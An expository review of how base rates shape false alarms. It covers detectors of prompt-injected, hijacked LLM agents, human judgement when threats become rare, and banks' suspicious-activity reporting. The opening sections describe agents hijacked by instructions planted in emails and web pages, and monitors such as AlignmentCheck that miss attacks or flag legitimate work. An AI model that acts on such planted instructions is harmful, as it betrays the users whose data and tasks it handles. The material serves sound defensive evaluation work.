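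Some detectors screen incoming text before the agent sees it and block anything that looks like a planted instruction. Others examine the trace (the record of the agent's tool calls and their results) for signs that the agent has started acting on an attacker's instructions. Harmless cases can resemble attacks for both kinds of detector, because ordinary emails and web pages often contain instructions, and users often want their agents to follow them.

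### Twelve false alarms for each real one

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of trace detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Hijacked runs are probably much rarer in real use.

Their own tests mainly used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (*AgentDrift*, 2026) generated with a language model. The agent is hijacked in 5,536 of them. Another 4,000 are ordinary, and in 1,500 the agent meets a planted instruction and refuses it. The remaining 1,500 are hard negatives, legitimate runs designed to look like attacks. In one, a user asks the agent to summarise an email thread for two colleagues. The thread includes a request to send a document to an audit address, and the summary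 mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. But the audit address belongs to the user's company, and every action is part of the task.

Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on 8,775 runs and tested them on 831 hijacked runs, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked training runs. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needs no training on these runs and has its own rule for raising an alarm.

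They measured how often each detector flagged hijacked and harmless runs, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate its precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%. This assumes that the runs stay the same as attacks become rarer. The table shows the results when 2% of runs are hijacked. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Hijacked runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per real one |
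|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls and length of results | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 17.5 |
| Behaviour and how often each tool is called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 12.2 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls (a neural network) | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 12.8 |
| AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 17.5 |
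| All the words in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 0 |

An AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.879 means that a randomly chosen hijacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time. Because each comparison uses one run of each kind, the result is the same whether half of all runs are hijacked or one in a thousand.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as hijacked runs become rarer. About half the runs in the test set are hijacked, and about 80% of this detector's alarms there are real. Among 1,000 runs of which 20 are hijacked, the same detector at the same threshold catches about 15 and also flags 188 of the 980 harmless runs, so about 7% of its alarms are real. If only one run in 1,000 is hijacked, that share drops to 0.4%. Detectors for agent failures that involve no attacker have the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent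 Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set where 87% of runs had failed, and warns that most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates.

The near-perfect result in the last row comes from a flaw in the data. Each category of run had its own template, so the wording revealed the category. The token "2026", for example, appears in 74% of ordinary training runs but in fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues tried the same detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, its AUROC was 0.520, about the same as guessing.

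Nobody knows how many real runs are hijacked, so the 2% rate is only an illustration. Successful attacks can be much rarer than attempts. In a public challenge where participants tried to hijack an email assistant, 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second completed the whole attack, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

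### The burden on unusual legitimate work

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flags 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision therefore depends on which harmless runs the testers include, even if 2% of runs are hijacked in every case:

| Harmless runs in the test | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.7% | 7.5 |
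| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% | 25 |

In the mixed test, hard negatives are 27% of the harmless runs but cause 55% of the false alarms. The detector flags this unusual legitimate work three times as often as ordinary work. A test without hard negatives would not show this difference and would make the detector look better.

Including hard negatives in a realistic proportion doesn't solve this if the testers report only precision. If 1% of harmless runs were hard negatives, precision would be 11.5%, almost the same as with none. Yet a user whose work regularly produced such runs would see about 39% of them flagged. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless run.

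The 39% rate doesn't apply directly to a real office, because a language model wrote these runs to look suspicious. Detectors also differ in how much more often they flag hard negatives than ordinary runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a simple detector that flags 11.6% of hard negatives and 10.5% of ordinary runs. It may do better on hard negatives because it can use cues such as whether a message goes outside the user's organisation. But it catches only 55% of hijacked runs.

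### Why a threshold for catching 80% can miss

A threshold is a fixed score, so the share of attacks it catches depends on how new attacks score compared with those used to set it. The neural network in the first table caught 68% of hijacked test runs, using a threshold that had caught 80% in training. Neural networks often give higher scores to attacks they have trained on than to new ones, which may explain the gap.

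The problem grows when an agent starts using new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains (email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work) and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. The detector that counts tool calls flagged 50% to 72% of harmless runs, up from 12% to 32% in the same domains when its training had included their tools. Its counts of known tools were now all zero, which was rare in training, and its formula counted this as evidence of an attack, adding the same amount to every run's score. This can't change how the runs rank against each other, but it pushes many harmless ones over the threshold.

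Scores can also shift the other way. Another detector converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, so new tool names are less of a problem. When banking was left out of training, it caught only 34.5% of attacks in that domain. In web browsing, it still caught most attacks, but its false-alarm rate was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% in the original test.

Training can prevent some false alarms. When the researchers hid all the tool names during testing, the neural network flagged 74% of harmless runs, but a version trained with a fifth of the names hidden at random flagged no more than 7%. They also reset the detectors' thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, so that each would raise about as many alarms as before. The tool-counting detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs, and the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

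None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.93 there, perhaps because it compares each action with the user's request. At a 2% attack rate, it would still raise about nine false alarms for each real one with Llama, and about two with Claude. The Claude figure on AgentDrift was 17.5, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence about another. The AgentDojo result may also overstate AlignmentCheck's accuracy, because Meta had already evaluated it on that benchmark.

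### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

A detector that screens incoming text can stop an agent from finishing its task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how often this would happen with fifteen published detectors. He replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, so all 339 tool results were harmless. The detectors flagged between 0% and 78.5% of them, and one detector flagged 93% on a second benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a typical task has three or four tool results and one flag is enough to stop it.

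One flagged result contained only a notice that a password had been updated. Such messages are routine for an agent, but many detectors were trained on prose and chat messages, with little text in this format. ProtectAI v2 flags only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so its false alarms come partly from unfamiliar formatting, like those of the malware classifier that flagged harmless programs built with an unfamiliar compiler.

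Changes to the formatting reduced false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from tool results, the false-alarm rate of a detector called PIGuard fell from 20% to 6.7%, and it caught almost as many attacks as before. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Without the label, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of harmless results on AgentDojo and 85.6% on the second benchmark. Labelling the text as a tool result cut these rates to 10.6% and 4.4%.

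Raising the threshold does not make a poor detector useful. When the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless results, ProtectAI v2 catches 0.5% of AgentDojo attacks, less than the 1% that random flagging would catch. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text in the format that agents receive, catches 82.2% at the same false-alarm rate.

Text about security can also cause false alarms, because it uses the same words as attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three words common in attacks. Several newer models flag almost none of them. One exception in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) is Granite, which flags 1.8% of the sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

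Harmless requests from real users are harder for detectors to classify. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that flags only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flags 31% of 872 harmless prompts that they chose from public collections because they mention subjects such as security or instructions for AI models, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts written specially for the test. A simpler detector gave a 0.85 probability of attack to a request for help protecting a legal research tool from hijacking.

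Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives to the training data. False alarms on the specially written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public ones they stayed at 31%. The added examples resembled the specially written prompts, so the detector had probably learned to recognise that style. Adding more of them didn't help, and Shire and Kim haven't tested hard negatives from the public collections. Changing the threshold wasn't enough either, because many of the harmless prompts scored as high as obvious attacks.

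### False alarms on web pages

Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained a planted instruction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the format, and GPT-5.5 flagged 19% to 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% but missed more attacks. On HTML pages, the reported accuracy implies that it caught about 80% of attacks, while Astra caught about 96%.

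The researchers also trained a small detector on such pairs. The two pages in a pair have the same topic and layout, so the detector can tell them apart only by the planted instruction. It flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages and scored better overall than any of the larger models. However, the test pages came from the same process as the training pages, which may have improved its results. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 95% of attacks on a benchmark whose data it had partly trained on, but 2% on AgentDojo. Its false-alarm rate was 1% on both.

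Data from a browser agent in public use provide some evidence about false alarms outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues collected about 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged, along with a sample of pages that contained suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 1.09 million pages and asked three language models to check each one twice. The models found an injection in at least four of the six checks on only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real.

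Nine false alarms for each real injection don't show that the classifier's gain is too high. At the prices Chen and colleagues report, a leading model can check a page for between 2 and 18 cents. Checking all ten flagged pages would cost less than $2, which is cheap if the injection could have led the agent to leak a user's private data. If the agent instead blocked every flagged page, users would lose access to about nine harmless pages for each attack stopped, and a higher threshold might serve them better.

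## How people judge when threats become rare

A detector's alarms usually go to people, who also decide how sensitive it should be. When the thing they are looking for becomes rare, people in some experiments begin to miss it, while people in others begin to see it in harmless cases. People may also stop believing a machine's alarms if most turn out to be false.

### Missing rare targets

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes the best-known experiment on missed targets, in which volunteers searched artificial images of baggage. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear in one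 image in ten or fewer. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

When targets become rare, searchers miss more of them, but they also raise fewer false alarms, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes. This happens when people raise their threshold for saying "yes", which psychologists call the criterion. Tiredness or boredom can't fully explain the pattern, because a tired searcher would find it harder to tell targets from harmless objects, and so would miss more targets without raising fewer false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect as largely, though not entirely, a shift in criterion. Searchers also give up sooner and look at fewer objects in each image, so they sometimes never look at the target. A few misses may be slips by people who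 have got used to pressing the "absent" key.

A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake, since the optimum threshold also rises as targets become rarer if the cost ratio stays the same.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found this in US airport security officers searching carry-on bags for threats, and further studies found it in radiologists. Reported miss rates reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The screeners' rate alone doesn't show how much rarity contributes, because some hidden items would be hard to find however often they appeared.

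The effect also appears in computer security. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock gave 30 people 300 emails each. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. The rarer the attacks, the less accurately people detected them.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the misses, such as making people search in pairs or answer more slowly. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people whether each answer was right. This also increased false alarms, as we would expect if the bursts lowered the criterion without making anyone better at recognising targets.

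### Widening the category

In the opposite effect, people count milder cases of something as it becomes rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. This share then fell to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. Towards the end, the first group judged many mid-range dots to be blue that they had not judged blue at the start. The other group's judgements hardly changed.

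The researchers repeated the experiment with variations, then replaced the dots with computer-generated faces that varied in how threatening they looked, and with proposals for scientific studies that varied in how ethical they were. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that would cause itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

| What people judged | Participants | What changed | Coefficient |
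|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue fell from 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| Dots | 39 | Same, after a warning that blue would become rarer | 21.7 |
| Dots | 91 | Same, no special instruction | 22.0 |
| | | Same, with an instruction to be consistent | 27.8 |
| | | Same, with the instruction and a possible $10 bonus | 15.3 |
| Dots | 37 | Blue fell gradually | 15.9 |
| | | Blue fell abruptly | 15.3 |
| Dots | 22 | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
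| Faces | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| Proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

The coefficient comes from a statistical model and measures how the change in people's judgements over the session differed from the change in a group whose mix of items stayed the same. It isn't the percentage of items that people reclassified, and its size for dots can't be compared directly with its size for faces or proposals. The negative value means people narrowed their idea of blue when blue dots became common.

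The warning didn't remove the effect. Asking people to be consistent seems to have made the effect larger, and adding the bonus to that request made it about 30% smaller than with no instruction. But only the five most consistent participants got the bonus, so this is a weak test of what someone would do to keep a job.

Levari later offered an explanation based on range-frequency theory, an older theory that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the most extreme items they have seen and partly by how it ranks among all of them. For example, a dot 45% of the way from the purplest to the bluest is slightly on the purple side. When both halves of the range are equally common, 45% of dots are more purple than this one. When 94% of dots come from the purple half, about 85% are more purple, so the same dot ranks among the bluest that people see.

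This explanation also suggests how to prevent the effect. In 2022, Levari extended the range of the rare category as it became rarer, so that borderline items kept their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect then shrank or disappeared. The earlier results still stand, but people seem to be comparing each item with the others they have seen rather than looking harder for something because it has become scarce. If so, a security analyst who still sees an occasional blatant attack may be less likely to start treating odd but harmless events as attacks.

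It is also unclear how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor point to studies in which judgements of women's body size shifted but judgements of men's did not, which wouldn't be expected if the mechanism were purely statistical. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. It erred in the other direction, missing 39% of the items in the rare category. But the network had learned from correct answers, which Levari's participants never received.

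### Why rarity has opposite effects

Being told the correct answers seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, using 748 images of white blood cells. Participants had to pick out blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. The researchers analysed results from 25 novices and 21 people who worked with blood samples, mostly medical technologists. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback on each answer and 360 without it. In both halves of the test, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after the first 120 images.

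With feedback, both novices and experts used a stricter criterion when blast cells became rare, though the experts changed theirs less. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion by a statistically significant amount. Neither kind of feedback made people reliably better at telling the two types of cell apart.

Feedback could make people stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts are rare. Suppose a novice catches 64% of blast cells and wrongly flags 36% of normal ones, roughly the accuracy of the novices in the study. If half of 100 cells are blasts, the novice makes about 18 errors of each kind. If only 20 are blasts and the novice uses the same criterion, there are about seven misses and 29 false alarms. Someone who learns of each error will see mostly false alarms and start saying "blast" less often. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance the two kinds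 of error.

Without feedback, people know only how often they have said "yes". If they rarely say it, they can't tell whether targets are rare or they are being too strict. When the category has no clear boundary, they may start to include borderline cases.

The two effects therefore tend to occur under different conditions:

- People miss more when they learn whether their answers were right, or when they already know from experience that targets are rare. The effect occurs for targets with a clear definition, such as a gun in a bag, and also for vague ones.
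- People widen the category when they get no feedback, don't know the base rate and have to judge something vague, such as whether a proposal is unethical.

These conditions don't fully predict the outcome. Levari's participants widened their category of blue even when they knew that blue dots would become rarer. Other studies asked people to judge, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. One found a shift towards saying "yes" to rare targets, another found a small shift, and a third found none. Lyu and colleagues consider the low-prevalence effect the more consistent of the two effects.

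The order of the tests also mattered. Novices who had first judged rare blast cells with feedback remained strict in the next test, even though half of the cells were now blasts. Their average criterion was 0.89, where 0 means no preference for either answer. At the accuracy used in the calculation above, they would catch only about 29% of blast cells and wrongly flag about 11% of normal ones. Novices who started without feedback had a criterion close to 0. A person who has adapted to a quiet period may remain too strict when attacks become common, at least until they get feedback.

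A security analyst's job has features of both kinds of experiment. Analysts know that real attacks are rare, which should make them less willing to call something an attack, and investigating an alarm often shows that it was false. But a missed attack may stay hidden for months, and whether an unusual login looks suspicious is partly a matter of opinion. The experiments don't show which influence is stronger. The low-prevalence effect is well established among professionals who search images, but the evidence for category widening comes from students judging dots, faces and proposals, so applying it to analysts or to the managers who set thresholds is an inference.

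### Discounting alarms that are usually false

People also have to decide how far to trust a machine's alarms. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less often or more slowly to alarms that are usually false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier laboratory studies in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and responded to roughly that share of alarms. Other studies found that people responded more slowly to unreliable alarms because they took time to check them. When people had no good way to check, they tended to respond to all alarms or to none.

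Responding to alarms only as often as they are right can be a bad policy. If an alarm is right 25% of the time and a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to respond to every alarm. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of them will ignore three quarters of the real events.

In 2019, William Roden and his thesis adviser Lucas Layman tested whether false alarms have a similar effect on people who review network alerts. They recruited 52 volunteers, mostly students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. All the alerts concerned "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two distant cities in less time than the trip would take. The cause may be a stolen password, but *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) also included harmless cases, such as a user with a virtual private network (VPN) or a phone that connects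 through its home country.

The 2023 paper compares 25 people for whom half of the alerts were false with 26 for whom 86% were false. Each participant reviewed 50 alerts and decided which to pass on to a senior analyst. Participants had a written guide explaining how to judge the alerts, but they didn't learn whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
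| Real attacks among the 50 alerts | 25 | 7 |
| Share of real attacks passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of real attacks passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all answers that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the share of attacks caught was not statistically significant, but the fall in precision from 80% to 33% was significant, and the paper concludes that a detector with 50% false alarms would make analysts more accurate. But precision would have fallen even if the groups had judged alerts in the same way. On average, the first group passed on 78% of real attacks and about 28% of false alarms. At those rates, someone who reviewed seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would pass on about five of the attacks and 12 of the false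 alarms, for a precision of 31%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more false alarms made people worse at judging individual alerts.

The longer time is better evidence of a burden, but the groups weren't fully comparable. Both papers describe the assignment as random, but Roden wrote in his thesis that he mistakenly put all 20 participants from one class into the first group. People who volunteered outside class generally took longer, and most of them were in the second group.

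The thesis also reports different detection rates. In it, 96% of the second group's alerts were false and only two were real attacks. That group caught 98% of the real attacks, compared with 84% in the first group. The average times are the same in both accounts, so they almost certainly describe the same sessions. The authors seem to have reclassified five alerts as real attacks before publishing the papers. If so, their labelling of those five alerts determined whether more false alarms appeared to improve detection.

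Even without these problems, a task that takes less than half an hour can't show whether an analyst will start to ignore alarms after months of false ones. Experiments with other kinds of alarm support the cry-wolf effect, but for network analysts it remains mostly an inference.

If it does occur, it reduces the benefit of a more sensitive detector. In the earlier example of a million events, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 raises the number of attacks flagged from 5.0 to 8.4. Suppose the analysts ignore 10% of real alarms at the higher threshold and 40% at the lower one. They would respond to about 4.5 attacks before the change and 5.0 after. The change would add about 3,000 false alarms for each additional attack they respond to, instead of the 485 calculated for an analyst who ignores no real alarms.

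### Blame for missed attacks

The person who sets the threshold may have different incentives from the person who reads the alarms. A manager can lose a job over a missed attack, while false alarms mostly burden analysts and users. The manager may then act as though missed attacks were more harmful, relative to false alarms, than they really are.

Suppose a miss in the million-event example is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but the manager bears all the harm of a miss and only a tenth of the harm of false alarms. The manager's best threshold is about 2.6, while the best threshold for everyone together is about 3.2. The lower threshold catches 9.2 attacks instead of 7.9 but raises the number of false alarms from about 1,100 to 5,600. That is about 3,400 more false alarms for each additional attack caught, although catching an attack is worth only 1,000 false alarms.

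The same reasoning can lead to too little sensitivity. If a breach mainly harms a company's customers, its managers may not bear the full consequences of missing an attack. Whether people lean toward misses or false alarms depends on who bears the consequences of each, and penalties can change that, as when regulators fine banks for failing to report suspicious payments.

Research on hindsight gives some reason to expect that people will blame others too much for misses. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied this to precautions in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a measure to prevent flood damage, and most thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the city had declined and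 a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent. A manager who expects to be judged in hindsight therefore has a reason to take precautions that seem unnecessary. People seldom scrutinize false alarms as closely, because each one does little harm.

Accountability doesn't always have this effect. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their decisions. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it. Those who don't know, and who expect to be asked how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out, are more likely to consider both sides. A manager who answers to a board that wants no breaches might therefore choose a very sensitive detector, while one who has to explain how they weighed missed attacks against false alarms might choose more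 carefully.

Rewards can also affect how well people find rare things. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets quickly and accurately, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. However, the participants weren't setting a detector's threshold or facing blame for a miss.

Evidence from security teams is mostly opinion. The 2023 paper on false alarms says that organisations prioritise catching intrusions over precision, but doesn't measure this. Roden, who had worked as a security analyst, observes that nobody cares about an analyst's performance until there is a mistake, and he agrees that catching attacks should take priority. One participant in the group with more false alarms reported that they had "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Participants faced no penalty for misses,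 so fear of blame isn't needed to explain such caution.

There are also signs of pressure to reduce sensitivity. People add exceptions to detection rules to suppress false positives, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Exceptions make a rule less sensitive, so an organisation might demand a sensitive detector after an attack and then gradually weaken it as false alarms become a burden.

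The experiments show that hindsight makes a failure to take precautions look worse and that people adapt to the audience they must satisfy. It is plausible that this leads managers to make detectors more sensitive than is optimal, but none of these studies tracked a detector's threshold before and after its operator was blamed for a miss. Testing the inference would require records of the threshold, an independent estimate of the costs, and a comparison with managers who had not faced the same blame.

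## Banks' reports of suspected money laundering

Banks pay heavily for missed cases of money laundering and almost nothing for false alarms, so they have a reason to make their detectors too sensitive. Money launderers move the proceeds of crime through accounts and businesses until the money seems to come from a lawful source. Most countries require banks to look for this and report their suspicions to a government office. In the United States that office is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which passes the reports to law enforcement agencies. In the UK it is a unit of the National Crime Agency.

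US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals know this rule and split large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything that looks suspicious to them, such as a run of deposits just under $10,000. A shop that takes about $9,500 in cash every week produces the same pattern. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) that lawmakers deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't learn what to avoid and banks had to keep learning how laundering works.

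A bank that misses a case of money laundering can face a large fine. Riggs Bank paid $25 million in 2004 and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million. The fines are officially for poor detection and reporting procedures, but regulators judge those procedures by whether the bank reported transactions that later proved suspicious. They don't fine banks for reporting lawful transactions. Customers rarely complain about being reported, because the law forbids banks to tell them. One exception reached the newspapers in 2004, after a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

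### How fines can make reports less useful

Takáts, who published a later version of his paper in 2011, built a model of a single payment to show what this imbalance does:

1. The bank can monitor the payment, at a cost. If it does, it receives a private signal, high or low. Laundering usually produces a high signal and lawful payments usually produce a low one.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. A report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported the payment.
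3. The government decides how hard to investigate. More effort gives a better chance of finding the truth, but doubling that chance costs four times as much. The government therefore concentrates on the payments most likely to be laundering.
4. If investigators prove that a payment was laundering and the bank didn't report it, the bank pays a fine.

Once it has seen the signal, the bank will file a report if

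chance of laundering × chance that investigators find out anyway × fine > cost of a report

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 90 of the laundering payments and 990 of the lawful ones. A payment with a high signal has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. Monitoring a payment costs $10 and a report costs $50. Each proven case prevents $120,000 of harm, and an investigation certain to find the truth costs $10,000.

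If the bank reports only high signals, the government does best to investigate each reported payment hard enough to have a 50% chance of finding the truth, and each unreported payment hard enough to have a 0.67% chance. The bank's expected fine for not reporting a low signal is then 0.0011 × 0.0067 × the fine, which exceeds the $50 cost of a report once the fine passes about $6.6 million.

| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Cases proved (of 100) |
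|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $28,500 | Nothing, since monitoring isn't worth the cost | 0 | | 6 |
| $254,000 to $6.6 million | High signals | 1,080 | 8.3% | 45 |
| Above $6.6 million | Everything | 10,000 | 1% | 6 |

(Between $28,500 and $254,000, the model has no stable outcome in which each side sticks to one choice.)

When the bank reports everything, investigators know no more than if it had reported nothing. Their best strategy is to give every payment a 6% chance of discovery, so they prove six cases instead of 45. The bank has spent $600,000 on monitoring and reports that help nobody. More money for investigators wouldn't solve the problem. If they spread the roughly $2.7 million they spend when reports are useful evenly over all 10,000 payments, they would prove about 16 cases.

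The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If each proved case prevented $180,000 of harm instead of $120,000, the government would investigate harder, and the bank would be more likely to be fined for not reporting. The bank would then start reporting everything once the fine reached $4.4 million, so a fine of $5 million, which was harmless before, would make the reports useless. Takáts suggests that the US may have made this mistake when it increased fines after the attacks of September 2001.

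His first remedy is to lower fines. Supervisors could also promise banks with a good reporting record a period without fines. Another option is to charge a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the harm they cause by diluting other reports. In the example, the bank reports everything once the fine reaches $6.6 million, and a $50 fee per report would raise that threshold to $13.3 million. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee would still make each extra report more expensive. Software that makes reports cheaper has the opposite effect. If a report cost $10, the bank would report everything once the fine reached $1.3 million.

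Real banks don't report every payment, and their reports contain names, amounts and a written account that help investigators choose which reports to pursue. The model therefore exaggerates how much information over-reporting destroys. Even without that exaggeration, a higher fine leads a bank to report weaker suspicions, just as any detector's best threshold falls when misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. But the fine may not match the harm that a missed case does to society.

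### Evidence for and against over-reporting

Takáts compared his predictions with US figures. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicions rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered had hardly changed. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks seemed increasingly convinced that they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

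The figures fit the model, but they are national totals over a few years. Prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases for other reasons, such as a change in priorities after 2001.

Later research gives mixed results. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, studied the switch from fixed reporting criteria to letting banks judge the risk themselves. Governments had hoped this would reduce needless reports, but in most countries the number of reports rose and their quality fell, because banks feared penalties for not reporting. The Netherlands avoided this, and its supervisors relied more on teaching banks what to report than on harsh penalties.

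Italian data provide a more direct test of supervision. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't inspect. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, mainly when it led to a reprimand, a fine or some other action. The increase included both high-quality and poor reports, so these banks must have been missing some cases that the authorities wanted to see.

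dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy between 2009 and 2012. They estimated how much evidence banks required before reporting by comparing the number of reports in each province with the number of crimes that generate money to launder, such as drug trafficking. They concluded that banks had started to report on weaker evidence, which increased false reports and reduced missed cases. However, they calculated the evidence requirement from the number of reports, so it would tend to fall as reports rose whatever the banks were thinking. They also had no data on missed cases and inferred the reduction from their model.

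The two Italian studies are compatible, because a lower threshold normally brings in both more real cases and more false alarms. Neither result shows whether the extra real cases were worth the extra false alarms.

Banks can file a large number of reports because there is more laundering, not because they are too cautious. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dirty Money*, found that US banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and increase suspicious activity. In such places, lower fines might make the problem worse.

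### How many reports are useful

US institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's review of that year, up from fewer than 700,000 in 2004. The UK received 866,616 in the year to March 2025 (CILEx Regulation, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Banks sent 84% of them, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. UK numbers peaked at roughly 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

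Estimates of how many reports investigators use are old and rough. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports in a year. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further enquiries from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about 10% of reports in the EU led to further investigation. Both figures may understate use, particularly the first, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank.

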